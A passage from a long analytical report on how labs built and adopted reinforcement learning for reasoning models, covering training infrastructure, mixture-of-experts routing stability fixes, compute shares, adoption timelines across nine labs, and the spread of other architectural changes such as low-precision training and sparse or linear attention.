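If generation and training take turns, many GPUs sit idle while the slowest responses finish. One remedy is to generate a large batch of responses and use it for several updates. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and used them for 16 updates. Another remedy is to generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs. In PipelineRL, the version Khatri and colleagues prefer, the training GPUs send out new parameters after every update, and the generating GPUs switch to them partway through their responses.

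A single response may then come from several versions of the model, so the model trains on slightly outdated text. Khatri and colleagues let training get up to eight updates ahead before it had to wait. They found that PipelineRL reached about the same final performance as the batch method with considerably less computation.

#### Very long outputs

DeepSeekMath limited responses to 1,024 tokens in early 2024, and within about a year R1-Zero's limit was 64 times as high. A few responses near the limit can delay a whole batch. DeepSeek shortened the wait by using V3's ability to predict an extra token ahead. Other developers use partial rollouts, updating the model before the longest responses are finished.

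Some force the model to stop. In most of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues allowed 12,288 tokens of reasoning and then inserted a phrase that made the model give its answer. Varying response lengths also cause waste during training, because GPUs process text in blocks of equal size. DeepSeek sorted responses by length and packed them into fixed-length blocks with as little empty space as possible.

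#### Answer checkers and task environments

A mathematics problem with a single numerical answer is easy to check, but checking a solution to a programming problem requires tests and a safe place to run the model's code. For larger software tasks, the model has to read files, make changes and run tools over many turns, so developers build task environments, which are working copies of a software project or website where the model can act.

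These environments are slow to run. DeepSeek wrote that long evaluation times had kept it from using much reinforcement learning on software engineering, and that R1 was therefore not a huge improvement over V3 in that area. It planned to fix this by running evaluations in the background.

Writing and many other tasks have no reliable automatic check. Epoch AI suggests this is one reason reasoning models improved much more on competition mathematics than on a test of creative writing. Each new kind of task needs its own checker, so labs have to keep building them.

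### Why experts made training less stable

The software that writes the rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, even with identical parameters, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order changes the last digits. The mismatch matters even for dense models. When Khatri and colleagues used 32-bit numbers in the final step of the calculation, the highest success rate they projected for their training method rose from 52% to 61%.

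In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding errors can also change which expert the router picks, as they can in pretraining. The generating software and the training software may then use different experts for the same token, so training adjusts an expert that wasn't used to generate it.

*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The group, from Xiaomi and Peking University, had Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems and then ran the same text through the training software. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. A standard measure of the gap between the two sets of probabilities was 2.4 times as large as for a dense Qwen model.

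The router also changes as the model learns. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports that about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response change after each update. A token's probability then comes from a partly different network, so GRPO's ratios swing wildly and training can collapse, sometimes irreversibly.

#### Alibaba's sequence-level ratio

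Alibaba's answer was an algorithm called GSPO, which replaces the ratio for each token with one for the whole response:

s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

T is the number of tokens in the response, and each w is the ratio for one token, as in GRPO. Suppose a change of expert doubles the probability of one token in a 5,000-token response and leaves the others unchanged. That token's ratio is 2, well above the upper limit of 1.27 that the team used for GRPO. The ratio for the whole response is 2^(1/5,000), or about 1.00014, which is below the upper limit of 1.0004 that the team used for GSPO.

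When a response exceeds the limits, GSPO discards all of it. The team found that GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently, which suggests that GRPO's token-by-token corrections mostly added noise. Alibaba used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models. In an independent test by Ma and colleagues, GRPO collapsed at step 120 with a best average score of 48.8 on four mathematics tests, while GSPO reached 66.8 without collapsing.

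#### Replaying the router's choices

Before GSPO, Alibaba had used routing replay, in which the software records which experts the model used before an update and makes the model use the same ones when computing the ratios. Ma and colleagues instead record the experts during generation and use exactly those experts in training, which also removes the mismatch between the two kinds of software. In their measurements, this reduced the gap in probabilities almost to the level of the dense model.

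Alibaba's team argued that GSPO made replay unnecessary. A few months later, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that the same team had found replay essential in some circumstances. The team used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours on experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model. When they used each batch for a single update, a basic algorithm with a correction for the mismatch was the most stable. When they used a batch for several updates, training stayed stable only with both clipping and replay. These experiments used token-by-token ratios, so they don't contradict the results for GSPO.

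Replay can force the model to use experts that its current router would not have selected, and *PR2* (2026) shows that replay is stable only while the recorded choices remain close to the current ones. The records also take up space. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of training, stores one 32-bit number for each expert chosen, in every layer and for nearly every token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers and uses eight experts per token in each, so the records for a single response of 32,768 tokens take up about 50 megabytes.

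How much this slows training depends on the software. Ma and colleagues report a slowdown of 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) reports 32% with veRL, another training package, and 1.9% with its own system, which moves the records in the background. According to *Miles v0.1*, replay may do little when generation and training run at the same time, because other sources of mismatch remain. The package's reference run for the large model GLM-5.2 does not use replay.

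The instability was therefore a real but manageable problem with combining the two changes. DeepSeek had already trained R1, a mixture-of-experts model, before these papers appeared, and R1's author list credits one researcher with work on this problem. The published remedies changed the training software and kept the experts.

### The share of compute, then and now

Reinforcement learning at first added little to the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute.

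Compute for reinforcement learning then grew quickly. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If a lab starts with reinforcement learning at 4% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 40%, and a second would bring it to four times pretraining compute. Amodei made a related prediction in early 2025, that the period in which several companies could cheaply produce a good reasoning model would soon end.

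The public figures for 2026 are less dramatic. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports about 1.4 million GPU hours of reinforcement learning, or 17% of all the compute for its family of models, excluding some data generation. That is almost ten times R1's total in hours. But it equals about 20% of the compute used for everything else, which matches Epoch AI's upper limit for the early models. We can't tell from one family how much the largest closed labs use, and their share may be much higher.

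*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and suggests that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. For a model with 20 million parameters, that share rose from 5% with the smallest budget to 32% with the largest. Early on, a better pretrained model helped more than more reinforcement learning, but the returns from pretraining diminished. The model was thousands of times smaller than a commercial one, so the trend is more useful than the percentages.

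Even a correct figure for total compute can leave out large differences in how developers use it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) argues that they should also report how they divide compute between generating rollouts, updating the model and judging the results.

#### Predicting the return on more training

Before a lab spends far more on reinforcement learning, it needs some idea of what it will get. Pretraining had reliable formulas for this, but reinforcement learning did not, and Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to develop one:

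R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B]

- R is the share of new problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain.
- B determines how steeply performance rises.

If B is 1, the model has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, three quarters at three times that compute and 90% at nine times. The group fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of training a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and the curve closely predicted performance up to 100,000 hours. Some popular training methods looked good in short runs but had a lower ceiling.

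*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that a simpler formula, in which performance rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, fits existing runs about as well. Both formulas reliably predicted performance in mathematics at up to twice the compute used to fit them, but were less reliable for programming and planning. A lab can therefore plan its next doubling of compute with some confidence, but the results of a tenfold increase are less certain.

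### What changed and what stayed

Unlike mixture-of-experts, which changed the network's architecture, reinforcement learning for reasoning kept the architecture and added a new training objective after pretraining. DeepSeek trained R1 on the same type of GPU as V3 but used a quarter as many.

Labs had to write substantial new software, but much of it connected systems they already had. The checkers and task environments had the least precedent, because neither pretraining nor serving customers had required a program to check whether an answer was right.

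| Rebuilt | Kept |
|---|---|
| Training signal: rewards for checked answers, in addition to next-token prediction | Pretrained weights: training starts from an existing language model |
| Training loop: the model writes its own training text, with new parameters sent to the generating software after updates | Architecture: the same transformer, whether dense or mixture-of-experts |
| Scheduling: generation, checking and training overlap, with special handling for very long responses | Chips: the same GPUs, although much more of their time goes on generating text |
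| Checkers and task environments: programs that compare answers, run code and let the model use tools | Serving software: packages such as vLLM and SGLang write the rollouts |
| Stability fixes: higher precision, whole-response ratios and replayed expert choices | Gradient descent: it still adjusts the parameters, with advantages setting the direction and strength |

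## How long reinforcement learning for reasoning took to spread

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model from any of the nine labs, on 12 September 2024. Four rivals presented reasoning models before the end of the year, and only Mistral and Meta took longer than six months. Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread faster than mixture-of-experts, but some rivals were already working on similar training before o1 appeared.

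### The first reasoning model from each lab

The starting date is unusually clear because OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that the company had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. It showed the model's score on AIME problems rising as OpenAI used more compute for training or for each answer. At first, people could use only an early version, which OpenAI (2024) called a preview and limited to 50 queries a week. The preview solved 44.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard chatbot model, and 74.4% for the finished o1. OpenAI released the finished model in December (BGR).

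Most rivals also began with a preview, so the table gives two dates for each lab. The first is when the lab first presented a reasoning model to the public. The second is for the earliest reasoning model that the lab did not label a preview, experiment or beta, and that it has confirmed it trained with reinforcement learning. Days count from 12 September 2024.

| Lab | First reasoning model | Days | First full release, method confirmed | Days |
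|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | 0 | o1, 5 December 2024 | 84 |
| Moonshot | k0-math, 16 November 2024 | 65 | Kimi k1.5, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 69 | R1, 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview, 27 November 2024 | 76 | QwQ-32B, 5 March 2025 | 174 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 17 June 2025 | 278 |
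| xAI | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 158 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 300 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 165 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
| Mistral | Magistral, 10 June 2025 | 271 | Magistral | 271 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 573 | Muse Spark | 573 |

Moonshot was the first rival by a few days, but its model handled only mathematics. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024), k0-math beat o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on four easier tests, by the company's account. On two sets of competition problems, it reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores. It also overthought questions as simple as 1+1. The article credits "enhanced learning", which is probably a mistranslation of the Chinese term for reinforcement learning.

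It is unclear when people could first use k0-math. TMTPOST's *Kimi Unveils New Math Reasoning Model, Rivals OpenAI's o1 Series* (2024) reported that it would reach users over the following weeks. But an interviewer in KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* described it as already online.

DeepSeek's preview has a firmer date. The company opened it to the public in its chat service on the day of the announcement and claimed that it matched o1-preview on AIME and another mathematics test (DeepSeek, 2024). Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that the preview came without a model card or a detailed account of its training. DeepSeek supplied both for R1 two months later. Moonshot published its k1.5 paper a few hours after DeepSeek's R1 paper, but The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* pointed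 out that k1.5 wasn't quite available yet.

Many people could use an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March 2025, 194 days after the release of o1-preview. Google didn't remove the "experimental" label until June, so counting from its removal makes the company look slower than it was.

#### Reinforcement learning or imitation

The previews are weaker evidence of adoption than the full releases, because their long chains of reasoning could have come from imitation. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model card for Alibaba's first attempt, lists the training stages only as "Pretraining & Post-training". Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, called the model clearly inspired by o1, but that doesn't show how Alibaba trained it. Willison (2025), in *QwQ-32B*, quotes Alibaba crediting reinforcement learning when it released the successor in March.

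Google was also vague at first. Its documentation, quoted in Willison's (2024) *Gemini 2.0 Flash “Thinking mode”*, described a model "trained to generate the 'thinking process'", which could describe either method. Google's later technical report on Gemini 2.5 states that Google trained its thinking models with reinforcement learning, starting with the December model.

Rivals could not easily have imitated o1, because OpenAI hid its raw reasoning and showed users a summary instead, partly for "competitive advantage". A rival could still train on o1's answers and summaries, but it would have had to get long chains of reasoning from somewhere else. That makes it more likely that DeepSeek and Alibaba produced long reasoning through their own training. QwQ-32B-Preview also tended to switch languages without warning, as R1-Zero did after pure reinforcement learning, though this is only weak evidence.

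Labs often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes fine-tuning the model on long worked reasoning before reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored 77.5 on AIME, slightly above the finished o1. A lab that trains a model this way counts as an adopter here, because reinforcement learning was part of the training even if imitation came first.

### The lags

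The next table compares these lags with the lags for mixture-of-experts, which are measured from the reports about GPT-4. As before, the count of five labs includes the lab that supplied the proof.

| | Reasoning, previews included | Reasoning, full and confirmed releases | Mixture-of-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying lag | 65 days (Moonshot) | 130 days (DeepSeek) | 5 months (xAI) |
| Spread lag | 98 days (Google DeepMind) | 174 days (Alibaba) | 8 months (Google DeepMind) |

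These figures don't depend much on doubtful cases. If k0-math doesn't count, DeepSeek becomes the first rival at 69 days. Longport notes that Moonshot released another reasoning model, k1, in December. That was a few days before Google's, so the spread lag stays at 98 days. Counting Grok 3, which xAI called a beta, would shorten the stricter spread lag from 174 days to 165.

The choice of starting event matters more. By Shlegeris's count, OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months. In November 2023, around the start of that period, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve school mathematics problems. Anyone who took the report seriously had a year's notice before the first rival appeared. The report was too vague to count as proof, but it may have led some labs to start early.

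Reinforcement learning for reasoning had an invention lag of about two and a half years, compared with over six years for mixture-of-experts. In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google published STaR, a simple form of reinforcement learning for reasoning. A language model writes out its reasoning, is trained on the attempts that reach the right answer, and repeats the process.

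### Meta's nineteen months

Meta was by far the slowest of the nine, and it hasn't clearly explained why. A lack of information doesn't explain the delay, since DeepSeek had published R1's weights and training recipe more than 14 months before Muse Spark appeared. The Decoder's *Deepseek-R1 triggers boom in reasoning-enabled language models* notes that Meta reportedly formed special teams to study and mimic R1. A shortage of chips doesn't explain it either, since Moonshot and DeepSeek adopted the method with far fewer.

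Meta also used reinforcement learning on difficult prompts to train Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, but the released models did not reason at length before answering. Meta said that a reasoning version would follow, but it doesn't seem to have released one. That September, Meta researchers published the weights of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems whose answers were checked. They released it for research only, so the table leaves it out, as it does the mixture-of-experts research models of 2021. Including it would cut Meta's delay to about a year.

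The most likely explanation is that Meta decided to replace its underlying model before building a reasoning product on it. Llama 4 had disappointed many users. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg set up a new lab and hired several researchers who had worked on o1 at OpenAI, including Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao. According to Meta, the lab then spent nine months rebuilding the company's training software, architecture and data.

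If this is right, Meta needed a new pretrained model before it could do the reinforcement learning, so its delay is a poor measure of how hard the method is to copy. The delay does show that a rich company can know a method, have the chips for it and still take more than a year to sell the result.

### Why nobody released one in 2022 or 2023

Most of the techniques behind o1 were familiar well before 2024. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* traces the idea to the trick of telling a model to "think step by step", which a paper introduced in May 2022. Labs were already using reinforcement learning on their chatbots, and later in 2022 DeepMind researchers trained a language model on school mathematics problems with rewards based on final answers. Many people suggested combining these ideas at larger scale, and R1 later showed that the combination needed no new architecture.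 So it is puzzling that no lab released such a model for two years.

One answer is that the pretrained models were too weak. GPT-4o averages 9.3% on AIME. If a model had that chance of solving every problem, about 79% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one correct answer. At a success rate of one in a thousand, fewer than 2% would, and nearly all the computation would be wasted. DeepSeek reports that its early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and that progress came when it moved to larger models.

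This answer fits 2022 well, and it also fits most of OpenAI's rivals in 2023, when few of them had a model as good as GPT-4. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI had GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. Labs could also have started with easier problems, as DeepMind did.

Missing tools account for some of the delay, but not much. Numerical answers are easy to check, and programmers already wrote tests for code. The main algorithms were available too, since OpenAI published PPO in 2017 and DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1. Generating long answers was a greater obstacle. The model behind the first ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 tokens for the question and reply combined, whereas R1-Zero eventually wrote answers of up to 65,536 tokens. Fast open-source software for generating text, such as vLLM, appeared only in 2023, though a lab with a reason to build its own could have done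 so earlier.

Secrecy explains the last part of the wait. If OpenAI had promising results by November 2023, it had ten months before the release to scale up, test and turn the work into a product. Those results would have come a little over a year after OpenAI had GPT-4, which is not long for a research project with an uncertain outcome. But OpenAI's secrecy can't explain why its rivals released nothing in the meantime.

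The remaining reason is that nobody knew the simple version would work, and some of the published evidence favored other methods. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported that judging each step of a solution worked much better than judging only the final answer. OpenAI was training a separate model to choose among finished solutions, which is a different task from training the model that writes them, but the result would have encouraged labs to pay people to mark individual steps. DeepSeek tried rewards for individual steps, and a search through possible partial solutions like the one used in game-playing programs, but gave up on both for R1. Failed experiments like these are also hard to interpret, because the idea may be bad or the code may have a bug.

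Labs could improve their models more easily by adding text and chips. As long as that worked, they had less reason to put their best people on an uncertain alternative. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told KrASIA that the main problem from the transformer to GPT-4 had been how to scale, but that the supply of high-quality text had now become the limit. He thought labs therefore had to change the learning algorithm.

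It was not obvious beforehand that even the finished product would succeed commercially. Each answer took much more computation than a chatbot's, and in OpenAI's blind comparisons, people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

Weak models and uncertainty about the benefits account for most of the delay. Google DeepMind's delay is the hardest to explain, because it had the chips, a long history in reinforcement learning and one of the closest published experiments. It may have pursued the wrong version of the idea. In July 2024 it announced AlphaProof, which used reinforcement learning to write mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. That approach gave completely reliable rewards, but it didn't produce a general chatbot that reasons in ordinary language.

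### How the method travelled

The most valuable information about o1 was that it worked, and OpenAI's announcement revealed that. The announcement also named reinforcement learning as the method and showed that more of it kept improving results, but it left out the algorithm, the training problems and the amount of compute. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. It contrasts this with subtle training tricks that leave no visible trace.

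Papers filled in some of the detail, and most of the useful ones were older than o1. They hadn't been enough to produce a reasoning model, which suggests that what many labs lacked was confidence that the effort would succeed. But o1 didn't settle every technical question. Many outsiders guessed that it searched through partial solutions as it answered, but couldn't check.

DeepSeek settled much of this in January 2025 by publishing R1's training recipe together with a model that anyone could examine. The Decoder, summarising a review by researchers in China and Singapore, notes that PPO and GRPO became much more widely used after R1. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* adds that the licence allowed people to train new models on R1's outputs. DeepSeek did so itself, releasing six smaller Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning.

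According to the same review, such imitation can bring models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters to a high level using only a few thousand carefully checked examples. It probably mattered most to universities and small companies. Among the nine labs, Mistral deliberately trained its larger Magistral model without any other reasoning model's outputs.

There is less evidence that rivals trained on o1's outputs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had signs of DeepSeek using its models in this way, but did not publish proof. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", meaning training one model on another's outputs. They cite DeepSeek's R1 paper for this, which describes distilling R1 into smaller models.

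People can also carry ideas from one company to another. In the RAND study, 20 experts rated leaks through people as highly feasible, and workshop participants warned that a major idea could get out in a casual conversation at a party. That doesn't show that reinforcement learning for reasoning leaked this way. The clearest staff moves, to Meta, came after OpenAI's seven other rivals had released reasoning models.

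### Who had started before o1

At least two labs had a large part of the method before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek had trained DeepSeekMath with reinforcement learning by February 2024. Alibaba released Qwen2-Math in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, and its reinforcement learning checked whether the final answer was correct. Neither model reasoned at nearly the length o1 did, but both companies had working software and a stock of problems with known answers. Google DeepMind had its earlier experiments and AlphaProof. Yang told KrASIA that Moonshot had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on", although he gave no date and had an interest in appearing original.

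These are the same four labs that presented reasoning models within 98 days of o1-preview. The proof probably made them speed up or redirect work they had already begun.

It is harder to tell when Anthropic and xAI started. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* mentions that, before o1, Claude sometimes wrote hidden notes between special tags, but a model can do this without reinforcement learning. Nine days after R1 appeared, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was among the companies that had found large gains from training models to reason with reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had started before R1 and possibly before o1. xAI released Grok 3 28 days after R1. A lab could complete a short training run in that time, but could hardly also build the software, prepare the training problems and launch a product, so xAI had very probably started before R1.

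That leaves Mistral and Meta as the labs most likely to have started serious work only after R1. The evidence for Meta is the report of special teams. Mistral's case rests only on the timing and on Magistral's use of a modified form of GRPO, which Mistral could have taken from DeepSeek's 2024 paper rather than from R1. Magistral came out 141 days after R1, and Muse Spark 443 days after. If both companies did start from R1, a lab without earlier work took between five and fifteen months to release a reasoning model, even with a published recipe and a pretrained transformer.

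## Whether fitting the transformer explains the speed

Mixture-of-experts took over six years to get from first publication to a flagship model, and reinforcement learning for reasoning took about two and a half. Both worked with the transformer, gradient descent and the GPUs that labs already owned, so compatibility alone can't explain why mixture-of-experts took more than twice as long.

Google had software for mixture-of-experts by 2021 and still made its next flagship model dense, so the delay is hard to explain by saying that the method fitted the transformer less well until engineers had written such software. Fit may better explain why rivals copied both changes within months. Two cases aren't enough to tell, so it helps to look at other changes, especially any that fitted well but spread slowly.

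### Seven other changes

The table counts any developer's flagship, because several of these changes began outside the nine labs. Most of the 2026 dates come from Raschka's gallery of model designs. The last column lists developers that later used the change in their own flagships.

| Change | What it replaces | First published | First flagship use | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit training | Most 16-bit arithmetic in training | 2018 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | DeepSeek (December 2024) |
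| 4-bit training | Much of the remaining 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic | 2020 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, March 2026 | None confirmed |
| Linear-attention and state-space hybrids | Most of the attention layers | 2020 | AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, August 2024 | MiniMax (January 2025, later reversed), Alibaba (February 2026), Nvidia (March 2026), Moonshot (July 2026) |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | Attention to every earlier token | September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Z.ai (February 2026), Tencent (August 2026), Mistral (October 2026), Moonshot (November 2026) |
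| Muon | AdamW, the usual rule for updating parameters | Late 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | Z.ai (July 2025), DeepSeek (April 2026) |
| Text diffusion | Writing one token at a time from left to right | 2021 | None known | None known |
| Layers run more than once | A single pass through each layer | 2018 | Z.ai's GLM-5.4, November 2026 | None yet |

#### Number formats

A computer can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster and save memory but cause larger rounding errors. Switching formats doesn't alter the network, the data or the learning method, so few changes could fit the transformer better.

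New numeric formats still took years to spread. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) tracks two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Some developers adopted each one within two years, half of models used it by about the third year, and it became the default within five. Epoch used software to search technical reports and code for 837 notable models, and identified the format for 272 of them. When Epoch checked 194 results by hand, it found eight mistakes.

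Those three years aren't directly comparable with the nine labs' spread lags, because Epoch counted a share of all notable models. Epoch also observed that early adoption tended to be in large models near the frontier, so the leading labs were probably faster than average.

How quickly labs adopted lower-precision training depended largely on when chips supported it. Researchers at IBM published methods for 8-bit training in 2018 and 4-bit training in 2020, but Nvidia's first data-centre chips with 8-bit units for training shipped in late 2022, and its first with 4-bit units about two years later. In both cases, the first flagship model trained in the new format followed little more than a year after the chips. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes the two larger models in that family as trained with a 4-bit format. In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning* (2026) described using a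 4-bit format to train a smaller model, which was pretrained on over 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia sells the chips, so it has more reason than most to show that 4-bit training works.

In May 2025 Epoch expected 8-bit training to become standard by around 2028, with 4-bit perhaps after that, so the first 4-bit flagship came earlier than it expected. The adoption of number formats supports Hooker's point about hardware and counts against the simpler claim that a method spreads quickly as long as it doesn't change the transformer.

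#### Linear attention and state-space layers

In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention replaces this with a running memory of fixed size, which the model updates at each token. State-space layers, of which Mamba is the best known, do something similar using a different method. With either approach, the work grows only in proportion to the length. But a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text, so developers usually keep some ordinary attention layers and call the result a hybrid.

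*HySparse* (2026) lists several such models from 2024 and 2025, including Jamba, MiniMax-01, Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. It also lists models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 3, which interleave full attention with sliding-window layers, where each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer outside the nine, adopted linear attention early and then dropped it. Its January 2025 flagship, MiniMax-Text-01, used linear attention in most of its layers, as did its reasoning model M1 that June. MiniMax estimated that renting the compute for M1's reinforcement learning cost only $534,700. M2, released in October 2025, went back to full attention in all 62 layers.

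MiniMax (2025) published an explanation the same month, written by Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, after many people had asked why the company had returned to full attention. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun considers evaluation the main obstacle. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time and in MiniMax's own small models. At a larger scale, it proved clearly worse at problems that require several linked steps of reasoning.

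MiniMax then devised tests for this weakness that took less computation, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up on them. Sun couldn't say whether these tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether other weaknesses remained. Harder tasks also need far more computation before a difference between two designs can be distinguished from chance. He calls this ironic, since the purpose of linear attention is to save computation.

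The remaining reasons concern the hardware and software used to run the model. In theory, linear attention needs less compute than full attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, which is not long for a large model. In practice, many linear designs leave the GPU idle while data arrives from memory, even in training. These designs were also more sensitive to rounding, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. MiniMax had not yet worked out how to combine linear attention with two standard ways of reducing the cost of a service. One is to store the processed start of a conversation for reuse, and the other is to have a small draft model predict several tokens for the large one to check. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

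MiniMax had also tried to convert M2 to a mixture of full and sliding-window attention by continuing its pretraining, in some cases for trillions of tokens. The table shows some of the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
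| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecoms | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The converted model did about as well as the original on short texts, and better on a few tasks, but much worse on long texts. Sun attributes the drop on long texts to some attention heads (the units that look back at earlier text), which learn early in pretraining to fetch information from anywhere in the text and which later training can hardly change. If so, starting from a model the lab already has, the usual way to save compute when testing a new design, can make the design look worse than it would if trained from the start.

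Readers quickly took the explanation as proof that efficient attention had failed. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a researcher whose team was working on hybrids, objects that MiniMax had not said this. Later releases support the objection. Alibaba's flagship of February 2026 used linear attention in 45 of its 60 layers, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 used it in 69 of 93 that July. Of the 93 models from 2026 in Raschka's gallery, 24 use linear attention or state-space layers for most of their attention, although several of the 24 are adaptations of others in the group.

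MiniMax itself took another route. In June 2026 it released M3, which uses sparse attention, in which each token still attends to the exact earlier text, but only to selected parts of it. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, including Sun, 2026) describes a small added component, the indexer, that scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens. The main attention then reads the 16 chosen blocks, at most 2,048 tokens in total, which always include the most recent block.

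At a million tokens, this cuts the computation for attention by a factor of 28.4. By the group's formula, reading the selected blocks takes 1/256 as much computation as full attention at that length, so nearly nine tenths of the remaining computation is in the indexer, which still has to score everything. On H800 GPUs, the actual speed-up was 14.2-fold for reading a prompt and 7.6-fold for writing. A test model with 109 billion parameters performed about as well with sparse attention as with full attention.

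Lai and colleagues chose sparse attention to "maximally reuse existing software and hardware infrastructure", and they report that an existing model can be converted to it with almost no loss. This is the best evidence in the record that fit affects what a developer picks, because MiniMax had two ways to reduce the computation needed for long texts and chose the one that suited its software and chips. But Sun's main complaint about linear attention was that nobody could tell reliably whether it worked, which would be a problem on any hardware.

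### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek had taken a similar step nine months before M3. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), sparse attention was the only architectural change from the previous version, and DeepSeek added it by continuing to train that version. Its indexer scores single tokens, not blocks:

score of earlier token s for current token t = w₁ × max(0, q₁·k) + w₂ × max(0, q₂·k) + …

Each q is a short list of numbers computed from the current token, and k is another computed from the earlier token. The product q·k is large when the two match. The weights w also come from the current token. The indexer takes little compute because it has few terms and can run in 8-bit precision. The main attention then uses only the highest-scoring tokens, typically 2,048 in the models in Raschka's gallery.

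Almost everything favoured adopting this change. It fitted the existing stack, DeepSeek published the weights and code, and a rival could try it on a model it already had. Z.ai, another Chinese developer outside the nine, used it in its flagship GLM-5, released 135 days after DeepSeek's first experimental version. According to the *GLM-5* model card, the method greatly reduced the cost of running the model. Moonshot converted Kimi K3's 24 remaining full-attention layers and released the result 100 days after K3.

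Among the nine labs, however, only DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot are confirmed to use the method after more than 13 months. By contrast, five labs had presented reasoning models within 98 days of o1-preview. Closed labs may be using sparse attention without saying so, and some open ones had substitutes. Meta's latest open model relies on sliding windows, and Alibaba has tried its own sparse design in an experimental model. The difference is still large given how easy the method was to adopt, and it suggests that labs move faster to match a rival's new ability than to match its lower costs.

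### Muon, a new rule for updating parameters

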